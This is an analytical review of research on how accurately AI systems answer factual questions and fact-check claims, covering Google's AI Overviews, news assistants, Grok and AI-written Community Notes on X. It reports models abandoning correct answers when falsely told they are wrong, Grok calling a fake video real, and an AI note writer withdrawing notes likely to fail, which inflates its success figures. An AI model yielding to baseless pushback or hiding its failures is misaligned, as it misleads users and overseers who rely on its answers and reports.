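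In a few days, a couple of researchers could hand-check all 137 answers marked wrong in Oumi's Gemini 3 round, along with a sample of those marked right. Webb reports no such check. Until someone does one, 91% is best read as an estimate that could be several points off. The improvement since October is more reliable, since Oumi used the same key in both rounds.

### From test questions to real searches

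The objection that the questions are unrepresentative is harder to answer. OpenAI's question writers had to find questions with one indisputable answer that would not change over time, and that at least one OpenAI model had got wrong. This produced a strange collection in which Haas and colleagues counted 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and a third of all the questions ask for a date.

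SimpleQA could understate or overstate how accurate Overviews are on ordinary searches. Ordinary searches are mostly easier than its questions, but it leaves out much that is difficult, such as breaking news, medical advice and questions whose premise is false. OpenAI built it to test models without internet access, so a search engine has an advantage, and the published answers could have ended up in training data. Nobody outside Google can say which of these biases is larger. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point was "somewhat valid" but that outside evaluation was still essential.

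Choosing more popular questions only partly helps. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes 2,104 questions that reflect widespread user interest, but its makers also selected them for being difficult for several open models. Although hard questions are needed to separate good models from better ones, estimating everyday errors requires a random sample of what people type. Google has that sample, but according to David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology, whom Ortiz also interviewed, it has not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data.

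The Times nevertheless used the 9% error rate to estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The calculation multiplies 5 trillion searches a year by 9% to get 51 million wrong answers an hour. It assumes that every search shows an Overview and that Overviews are wrong as often on real searches as on SimpleQA. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) instead assumes that half of searches show one. Xu and colleagues got an Overview for 13.7% of the trending queries they sent. The table shows how the total changes with these assumptions. The 3% error rate in it is invented for comparison.

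| Searches that show an Overview | Wrong answers an hour at a 9% error rate | At a 3% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51 million | 17 million |
| 50% | 26 million | 9 million |
| 13.7% | 7 million | 2.3 million |

Trending queries aren't a random sample of searches either, so the bottom row is no more official than the top one. Oumi's data can't supply the missing figure, because its software kept retrying when no Overview appeared. The total also leaves out false details in answers that were otherwise right. Even the smallest number in the table is large, but the largest is more than twenty times bigger, and the evidence doesn't show whether the true number is between them.

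These totals don't show whether Overviews leave people worse informed because, as The Decoder points out, Oumi did not test what searchers would have learned from the ordinary results. Someone who opened the three pages cited for the Marley museum could easily have got the wrong year too. In other cases the ordinary results were better. The Times describes a man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a newspaper headline about it. A fair comparison would give the same questions to two groups of people, one with Overviews and one without.

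Huo (2026), *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, compares AI answers with search engines on a narrower kind of question. NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, built queries around false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and spread them uncritically less often than search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. "AI answers" may therefore be too broad a category to compare with search, since a chatbot and an AI summary can handle the same falsehood quite differently.

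### Questions about the news

SimpleQA avoids questions whose answers change, as most answers about news do. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran an early test of how AI search tools cite news. In March 2025 its researchers gave eight tools excerpts from articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Nolan (2025), in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*, reports that the tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles and never declined to answer. Those products are long out of date, and identifying an article is a different task from judging a claim.

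The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much broader test. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, and the organisers chose them without regard to difficulty, which avoids part of Google's objection to SimpleQA. Instead of using an answer key, 271 journalists rated 2,709 responses against the facts as they stood on the day of each response. The journalists did not know which assistant had written each one.

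They found at least one significant problem in 45% of responses. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The 45% is not an error rate in Oumi's sense, because a response could get every fact right and still fail for having useless links. But some responses were plainly wrong. Weeks after Pope Francis died, Copilot named him as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same response.

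Gemini had by far the worst overall result, with significant problems in 76% of its responses. Its weakness was sourcing, where 72% of its responses failed. It had the fewest significant problems with general factual accuracy, at 14% of responses compared with 16–20% for the other three. Human judges using different questions therefore found the same gap in Google's chatbot that Oumi found in Google's Overviews, between being right and being checkable.

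The test differed somewhat from ordinary use. Each prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have produced more strained citations than a plain question would. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks during the test, which should have helped the assistants. The journalists who judged the answers worked for organisations that compete with these products for audiences, and the EBU was pressing regulators to act. However, project teams rechecked every significant problem the journalists reported, so they were more likely to catch false alarms than problems the journalists had missed.

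For the BBC alone, the share of responses with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round, in December 2024, to 37% in the second. Part of the fall may reflect easier questions, because the second round was a larger project that had to fix its question list earlier and so included fewer fast-moving stories. The switch from paid to free versions of some assistants may have had the opposite effect.

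In its press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covers the EBU's July 2026 call for new AI rules, still quoted the October 2025 results. Those results describe products built on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they don't measure the error rate of assistants at the end of 2026. The team also left out AI Overviews because they often failed to appear for news questions.

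Full Fact's first round of questions tested models before any fact-check was online, which neither Oumi nor the EBU did. Every SimpleQA question comes with at least two web pages that are supposed to contain the answer, so a search system has something to find. Several models corrected their answers in Full Fact's second round, which suggests that they depend on someone else having done the checking. That is a good reason not to apply a 91% score on settled facts to the first hours of a news story. Full Fact has begun to publish reports from its own benchmark, starting with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

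### Claims that no source settles

All these tests need someone to know the right answer. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, looked at what happens when an auditor tries to check whatever a model writes. They had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia of about a million articles from memory. The model started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, wrote one on each subject it linked to, and then did the same for the links in each new article.

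The audit covered 20,092 claims from articles on 2,010 subjects. For each subject, software searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so the article could not influence what it found. Another model, GPT-4.1-nano, then decided whether the evidence confirmed the claim, contradicted it or was insufficient.

| Links from the first article | Confirmed | Contradicted | Insufficient evidence | Subjects with a Wikipedia article |
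|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 84% |
| 6 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 51% |
| Random sample | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 57% |

As the subjects became more obscure, the confirmed share fell from 94% to 56% and the share that the evidence could not settle grew, but the contradicted share never rose above 2%. Saeed and Razniewski take this to mean that the model knows things outside sources don't cover, and that it does not assert more falsehoods as it goes deeper. The table can't establish that, because an auditor can contradict a claim only by finding a page with conflicting information, and there may be no such page for an obscure subject. Six links out, the false share could be anywhere from 1% to 44%, even if GPT-4.1-nano made no mistakes. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that the unsettled claims might be real knowledge or plausible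 invention.

A single score would hide this uncertainty. In the random sample, the error rate is about 1% if an auditor counts only contradicted claims as errors, and 32% if the auditor counts every unconfirmed claim. The result also depends on which sources the auditor checks. For one article, on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Saeed and Razniewski confirmed four of ten claims using Wikipedia and could not settle the other six. When they added a selected group of other websites, they found support for five of those six.

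## Comparisons with human fact-checkers and experiments on readers

When no published source settles a claim, an auditor can ask professional fact-checkers to judge it and compare their verdicts with the AI system's. Renault and colleagues did this for Grok and Perplexity, using the systems' public replies to users on X.

### Two chatbots and a panel of fact-checkers

The roughly 1.7 million requests in the study were mostly about politics, economics and current events. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Members of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans. Both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and crowds of raters had done in earlier research.

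On posts that both chatbots rated, they agreed 52.6% of the time, strongly disagreed 13.6% of the time (one rated the claim true and the other false), and differed more mildly on the remaining 33.8%. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports much higher agreement for early 2026. Perplexity's search model agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, but the paper counted only claims on which both systems reached a clear verdict. Excluding the milder differences from the 2025 figures raises agreement there to about 79% (52.6 out of 66.2), although some of the 52.6% may be posts that both chatbots rated as mixed. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about whether a claim deserves a clear verdict.

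Two chatbots can agree and both be wrong, so Renault and colleagues also compared Grok's and Perplexity's ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok's ratings matched the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's matched 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time.

Grok was not necessarily wrong about all of the 45.5% of posts on which it disagreed with a fact-checker. When two fact-checkers disagree, at least one of them is mistaken or the post has no single right verdict, so even a perfect chatbot could not match them both. Suppose every post has a right verdict, each fact-checker finds it with probability a, and fact-checkers make mistakes independently and never make the same one. Two of them then agree with probability a². If a² is 0.64, a is 0.8, and a perfect chatbot would match a fact-checker 80% of the time. Grok's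 54.5% match rate would mean that it was right on 0.545 / 0.8, or 68%, of the posts. If mistaken fact-checkers instead always chose the same wrong rating, Grok would have been right on about 59%.

Both numbers depend on untested assumptions. Fact-checkers read the same sources and may well share mistakes, and some posts are ambiguous. The test shows that the chatbots agreed with fact-checkers less than fact-checkers agreed with each other, but it can't show who was right when a chatbot and a fact-checker disagreed.

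The result also depends on the sample. Wack and Warren cite a later version of the study, which used 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. In that version, Grok-3 matched a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched each other 59.3% of the time. The gap between Grok and the fact-checkers shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4, and more than half of that change came from lower agreement among the fact-checkers.

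### The product people use

Renault and colleagues also tested versions of Grok through the developer interface, or API, and these agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the chatbot on X did. Their agreement with the fact-checkers was not significantly lower than the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. An auditor who tested only the API would have overestimated how often Grok's public replies agreed with the fact-checkers.

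OpenAI raised the same problem about Full Fact's trial, which also used the API. The chatbot on X may run a different version, follow different instructions or see more of the thread, and only xAI knows which of these explains the gap. Auditors should sample the chatbot's replies where these are public. For a private app, they have to enter questions as a user would, as Oumi did with Google's Overviews. Wack and Warren don't say how they accessed Grok-3 to get the 57.9%, so part of the improvement could come from testing a different product.

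Wack and Warren sampled public replies, using a random tenth of the matching requests from January and February 2026. They found that 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence, so most answers gave readers nothing specific to check them against.

Wack and Warren's data also show a weakness in tests built from fact-checkers' archives. Only 8% of verdicts across 39 fact-checking organisations were "true", because fact-checkers choose claims that look false. Grok, by contrast, rated 51.4% of the posts it gave a clear verdict on as true. That figure relies on Grok's own verdicts, but the share was almost the same (50.2%) when Wack and Warren used Perplexity as the reference standard on a smaller sample. True claims may therefore be half of what people ask about, but tests built from the archives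 contain few of them and so reveal little about how often a system rates true claims false.

### One fake video, 312 replies

Grok can also answer the same question differently for different people. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* describes how Grok responded to an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport. The video got 6.8 million views in June 2025. The user who posted it as real footage challenged others to check it with Grok. He then asked Grok himself, and it replied that the video was probably fabricated. Users went on to tag Grok 353 times and got 312 replies, some of which contradicted each other within the same minute.

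Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% said it showed real damage at a different airport. Some replies said text in the video read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Grok began to cite the note within about a minute of the earliest screenshot showing it, and used it 67 times to reject the video. Some later replies still called the footage real.

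An auditor who asked once before the note appeared would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing the error. Asking five times would have raised that chance to about seven in eight, if the replies varied independently. Averages can also hide such errors. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* describes a public dashboard that shows the median Grok reply for the most questioned posts. For the airport video, the median would have been a correct rejection, although a third of the early replies were wrong.

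News reports didn't always help. When users asked about another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok said the footage was authentic and cited real reports of the strikes from outlets such as CNN, though those reports were not about the video. By contrast, DFRLab found more than 170 replies about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, and Grok consistently said that it could not verify the story.

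DFRLab identified nearly 130,000 Grok posts about the conflict over four days but examined only some viral cases closely, so the 34% is not an error rate for Grok's war coverage. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported errors by Grok in the war that began in February 2026 too, in *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), manipulated content was far more abundant in that war than in the 2025 conflict.

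### Claims in thirty languages

Renault and colleagues studied only English requests. But Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 prompts in spring 2025 for *Asking Grok*, and most were in languages other than English. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages, using fact-checking organisations' verdicts as the reference standard. Accuracy varied considerably by language and topic.

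GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims. The 73% must refer to the claims it did classify, so it gave the right verdict on about 42% of all claims and a wrong one on 15%. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B declined only 10% and was 63% accurate on the rest, so it was right on 56% of all claims and wrong on 33%. Which model is the better fact-checker depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than no verdict.

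All five models made more mistakes on claims worded as facts than on claims worded as opinions. This is awkward because factual claims are the ones a fact-checker can settle. GPT-3.5 classed 60% of the claims as opinions. That seems high for claims that fact-checkers had chosen to investigate, but Saju and colleagues found only two classification errors when they checked 50 claims by hand.

These models are old. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 more recent ones on over 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. They concluded that even models that reason and search the web need someone to select the evidence for them.

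### What readers do with a verdict

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

An older experiment, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), had less encouraging results. ChatGPT's verdicts on political headlines did not, on average, help people tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*,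 participants saw 40 headlines, half of them true, and either judged their accuracy or said whether they would share them. One group saw no fact-checks, one saw ChatGPT's, one could choose whether to see ChatGPT's, and one saw human fact-checks.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication with a newer model. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each one, and rated their trust again. The chatbot was GPT-5.1 with web search, in left-leaning and right-leaning versions that drew on different news outlets. The table shows the average change in trust, with the first experiment before the slash and the second after it.

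| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 / +1.09 | −0.78 / −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 / −1.02 | +0.45 / +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 / +0.19 | −0.49 / −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a correct one raised it. A chatbot that always answers "true" or "false" must therefore label more than half of the true headlines correctly to raise trust in them overall. GPT-5.1 labelled 80–91% of them correctly. According to He and colleagues, ChatGPT had labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true in the 2024 experiment. The two studies are therefore compatible, because readers tend to follow the verdict and so benefit only if it is usually right. False alarms also changed trust two to four times as much as misses did.

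The finding on uncertain verdicts did not replicate. In the newer experiments, "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, but it raised trust in true headlines in some cases and lowered it in others. The studies measured different things (trust and belief), but it remains unclear how an honest "unconfirmed" verdict affects readers of breaking news.

He and colleagues did not assign the chatbot's errors at random, so the headlines it got wrong may differ from the others. They also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, and some participants may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it. These problems are unlikely to explain why trust moved toward the verdict even when the verdict was wrong.

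The chatbot's politics mattered little. Given a choice, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning version and 64% of conservatives the right-leaning one, but both groups generally followed whichever version they used. The main exception was that the chatbot raised trust in true headlines less when they were unwelcome to the reader's side and the reader saw the chatbot as politically distant. The AI label doesn't seem to put people off either. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people in which fact-checks worked just as well when readers knew AI was involved. The partisan split over Grok may therefore have more to do with the reputations of Grok and its owner, Elon Musk, than with AI or political slant, though one experiment isn't enough to be sure.

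The wording of a model's correction also affects what readers believe. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compared ways a model can respond to a false statement. English-speaking readers rated the statement as inaccurate 28.7% of the time when the model objected only indirectly, and still only 46.7% of the time when it refuted the statement explicitly. German speakers responded similarly, but among Chinese speakers only a reply that combined agreement with indirect pushback significantly changed beliefs. An auditor who gives full marks to any answer containing the correction will overestimate what readers learn from it.

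### Do users check the answers?

Users see far more AI answers than any auditor could. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults for Google and the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public service campaigns. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did.

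About a quarter said they compared the output with other sources, usually through a search engine. People gave practical reasons for checking, such as a client who would see the work or the embarrassment of passing on a mistake. Reasons for not checking were also practical. One person wrote, "I don't check the results because I'm using AI to be quick". Some had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the tool.

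These accounts are self-reported. Even if they are accurate, the 11% who said they checked when something looked suspicious were again relying on selective observation. A wrong year for the opening of the Bob Marley museum looks no more suspicious than the right one. Kelley and colleagues also worry that the errors that remain as models improve may be harder to notice. A few respondents compared several AI tools, but this can miss errors that the tools share.

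Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies on X typically reached only small audiences, which limits the chance that other people will catch mistakes the person asking misses. They also found that 76.8% of Grok's users called on it just once in nearly three months. Few users are therefore likely to see enough of its answers to notice a pattern of mistakes.

### Telling a model it is wrong

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much it helps when a user who spots an error points it out. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about code and mathematics, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential step. Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then revised the faulty answers with different kinds of feedback. The table shows how often the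 models fixed the planted error.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Wrong", with no details | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Says what the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Says how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

More specific objections helped more, and the weaker model gained most. Being told only "wrong" helped a little on average, but not for every type of error. When the planted error reversed cause and effect, Gemini fixed 84.8% of the answers without feedback and 79.6% after being told "wrong". That comparison covers about 100 answers, so the drop could be due to chance.

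Every answer in this test was wrong, which makes a bare objection look more useful than it is in practice, where users also object to correct answers. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answers were wrong whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. If a chatbot that is right 90% of the time reacted the same way, and users called 1,000 of its answers wrong without checking, it would lose roughly 200 to 290 correct answers and fix about six. Indiscriminate objections would help such a model only if at least about four in five of its answers were wrong.

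Giving a model reasons has a much stronger effect, whether or not they are good. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a model that could see its earlier faulty reasoning corrected 23% of its wrong answers after a note that gave only the right answer, and 71% when the note also explained why. But a false explanation made it abandon about 20% of its correct answers, compared with 2% for a wrong note with no explanation, so a user with a bad argument can do more damage than one who just types "wrong".

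An objection in a chat also changes only that conversation, unless the company collects it and uses it to change the product. A company that uses an AI judge to decide which feedback is worth using may discard the best of it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took cases in which Gemini fixed a planted error only with feedback, and used the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether the revision made with or without feedback was better. It chose the corrected one only 54.6% of the time and often preferred a more polished answer that still contained the error. In real conversations the figure was 34%, though this figure is less reliable because human reviewers often disagreed with the automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed. When Qwen3-8B wrote the revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the corrected answer about 81% of the time. The judge was therefore least reliable on errors that a model nearly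 as capable as itself could not fix without a user's help.

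## AI-written notes on X, judged by volunteer raters

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI model to judge corrections, whereas X uses volunteers. AI programs now write more than half of the Community Notes shown under posts, but a note appears only after enough volunteers have rated it helpful. X publishes the notes and the anonymised ratings, so outsiders can study how well the system works.

### From a request to a visible note

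Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the system from the inside, since they run it for X. A note goes through four steps:

1. A user requests a note with a button on the post, or asks Grok in a reply whether the post is true, which X also counts as a sign of doubt. X sorts these posts into four feeds for AI writers. The widest contains about 24,000 posts a day, and the narrowest about 430 that several people have flagged.
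2. A volunteer or an AI writer drafts a note. Volunteers can write about any post, but AI writers can only write about posts in the feeds.
3. Volunteers rate the draft helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as "good sources" or "note not needed". AI writers cannot rate.
4. Software combines the ratings into a score. If the score is high enough, everyone sees the note under the post. Otherwise the note stays hidden, either because raters rejected it or, far more often, because it is still waiting for more ratings or broader agreement.

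An AI writer first has to pass automated checks on 50 trial notes. Its daily quota then depends on its hit rate, which is roughly the share of its notes that raters approve minus the share they reject. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

Most posts are filtered out before anyone rates a note on them. X runs its own AI writer, the Community Writer, which received 682,889 posts from the widest feed in four weeks of June 2026. A model that predicts which posts will end up with a visible note discarded 83% of these. The Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts, its own filters let through notes on 8,981, and raters approved notes on 946.

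### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

A bridging algorithm favours notes that people who usually disagree both rate helpful. X's version uses matrix factorisation, a method that explains a large table of ratings with a few hidden numbers for each rater and each note. In its basic form, which the company published in 2022, it predicts the rating that rater u will give note n as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

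Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is how generous the rater is, i_n is the note's helpfulness score, f_u is the rater's viewpoint, and f_n is how strongly the note appeals to one viewpoint over the other. A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The software estimates all the terms together by choosing values that bring its predictions close to the real ratings. It has no information about anyone's politics, but in practice negative values of f_u correspond to left-leaning raters and positive values to right-leaning ones.

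Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1, right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1, and μ + i_u is 0.3 for everyone. Everyone on the left rates the first note helpful (1) and everyone on the right rates it unhelpful (0). The equations are 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 1 and 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 0, so f_n is −0.5 and the note's score, i_n, is 0.2. Three-quarters of each side rate the second note helpful, so its f_n is 0 and its score is 0.75 − 0.3, or 0.45. Indicator puts the publication threshold at 0.4. The second note is therefore published and the first is not, although 80% of raters rated the first helpful and only 75% rated the second helpful.

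The score also depends on the number of ratings. As Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain, the software adds a fixed penalty for scores far from zero, so that a couple of enthusiastic ratings can't publish a note. If the penalty is λ × i_n² and the other terms stay fixed, the best-fitting score is

i_n = n × d / (n + λ)

where n is the number of ratings and d is the score the note would get without the penalty. For the second note d is 0.45. With an invented λ of 1, the note would score 0.36 after four ratings, 0.42 after twelve and 0.44 after forty. It would miss the threshold at first and pass it later, though opinion of it had not changed. X's real software has further stages and filters, but the effect is similar. According to Miller and colleagues, a note effectively needs about ten ratings to appear.

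The penalty probably hurts "collaborative notes", which Grok has drafted since February 2026 and revised in response to volunteers' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that the revisions tended to raise the helpfulness score. But each revision counts as a new note, and only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. Even with all versions combined, collaborative notes had a median of five raters, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. Only 1.8% of collaborative notes became visible. They may also concern harder posts, since 76.5% of the posts had attracted no other note.

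### AI and human notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker ran an AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post, Grok searched the web and X for evidence, then GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note and drafted it. GPT-5-mini declined 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. The AI writer submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and Li and Bakker compared these with the 1,332 notes that people wrote on 814 of the same posts. In all, 42,521 volunteers gave the notes 108,169 ratings.

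The table shows the average share of "helpful" ratings per note.

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher than the human ones, although X labels the AI notes as AI-written. The advantage was less evenly spread in a statistical model that allows for differences between individual raters and notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was about 0.1 among left-leaning and neutral raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Another version of the model implies that strongly right-leaning raters, with a viewpoint above about 0.55, preferred the human notes, so the advantage does not extend to everyone in the right-leaning group.

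Raters were more likely to credit the AI notes than the human ones with good sources (58.2% against 51.2%) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). But they were more likely to call the AI notes unnecessary (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the AI had fact-checked a joke or an opinion. They called AI and human notes incorrect at almost the same rate (24.0% and 22.6%). The AI had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content, such as the Ryanair picture. Li and Bakker attribute this to its lack of specialised detection tools.

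Despite their better ratings, only 13.07% of the AI notes became visible, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. This is partly because the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and the penalty for few ratings lowered their scores. Li and Bakker tried several ways to make the comparison fairer.

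| Notes compared | AI notes visible | Human notes visible |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Rescored using only people who rated every note on the post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The gap mostly disappears, which supports their explanation, but no row shows a clear AI lead. The comparison of notes written within an hour of each other covers only 405 notes, too few to rule out a gap of several points either way. Requiring at least 30 ratings may also distort the result, because becoming visible probably brings a note more ratings.

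The last row is the best test of the notes themselves because the same people rated both kinds. Its percentages are low because it counts only a few of each note's ratings. The AI notes had a slightly higher average score (0.21 against 0.18). That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference in visibility could be. When one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties, the AI note won 15.8% and the human note won 13.2%.

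### Why another count gives the opposite result

In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, the R Street Institute, a US think tank, analysed all 423,915 notes written on X between September 2025 and March 2026. It reports that 18.0% of the AI notes became visible, compared with 8.9% of the human ones. De and colleagues found a smaller gap for February to May 2026, when 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes became visible.

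These results are compatible with Li and Bakker's because the two studies counted different sets of human notes. People can write about anything, including obscure posts, crypto scams and posts they consider accurate. In R Street's data, 17.6% of human notes were on posts that the writer had marked as not misleading, an option AI writers don't have. Li and Bakker counted human notes only on posts that users had flagged and that their AI had judged worth correcting. On those posts, people succeeded about twice as often as they did overall.

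An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose raters approve 20% of human notes and 18% of AI notes on flagged posts, and 5% of human notes on all other posts. If people write 200 notes on flagged posts and 800 on others, raters approve 80 of the 1,000, or 8%. The AI writes only on flagged posts, so its overall rate is 18%, more than twice the human rate, even though its notes do slightly worse than human notes on those posts.

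A shortage of ratings can't explain the low human rate in R Street's count, since human notes received about 81 ratings each and AI notes about 55. The AI figure is also partly a result of selection, because X restricts AI writers that do badly and gives successful ones larger quotas. Li and Bakker's 13.07% comes from a single AI writer.

R Street prefers a different measure, which counts only the notes that received a final verdict. By this measure, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes succeeded. R Street then assumes that 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would have done as well as the rated ones, and projects 6,193 more visible corrections if volunteers rated them. This is selective observation again. Miller and colleagues point out that volunteers are free not to rate notes they don't find helpful, so the notes with few ratings are probably worse than the others. The measure will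 also overstate the success of AI writers that delete their failures. The Community Writer monitors incoming ratings and withdraws notes that seem unlikely to succeed, often before raters can formally reject them.

### Who runs the AI writers

*X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), a Tow Center analysis for the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day in autumn 2025. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. R Street had predicted that AI would write 10–20% of all notes by the middle of that year. In June, the Community Writer alone wrote 41% of all notes and 52% of visible ones.

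Indicator described the people behind the bots as a "tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". R Street attributed the most productive AI writers to small-scale operators, often individuals, although it also said that the operators' identities are unknown. In October, DiResta reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X itself runs the six dominant AI writers.

The paper by Miller and colleagues, published in September, supports DiResta. It says the Community Writer belongs to X and uses several accounts, but does not say how many. If X's program wrote 52% of visible notes in June, it very probably wrote much of the 50.3% that Indicator had counted a few weeks earlier. The description of hobbyists and researchers does fit some smaller writers, including Li and Bakker's and DiResta's. It may also have fit most AI writers in 2025, since none of these sources says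 when X's program became dominant.

X owns the Community Writer, but its notes must still go through the raters. According to Miller and colleagues, it uses the same public interface as outside programs, under the same quotas, and X has published its code and a list of its accounts. Outsiders can therefore check a good deal. But X also sets the quotas, designs the feeds and maintains the scoring software, and it now has the largest stake in the outcome.

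The concentration also makes shared errors more likely. Both of the Community Writer's drafting models are versions of Grok, as is the main filter that predicts whether raters will approve a draft. Grok's direct answers to "is this true?" match fact-checkers' verdicts only a little more than half the time, and a user who doubts one may get a second opinion from a closely related model. Some human notes also rely on Grok, with 2.6% of those in Li and Bakker's sample citing a Grok page as a source.

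### Are human writers leaving?

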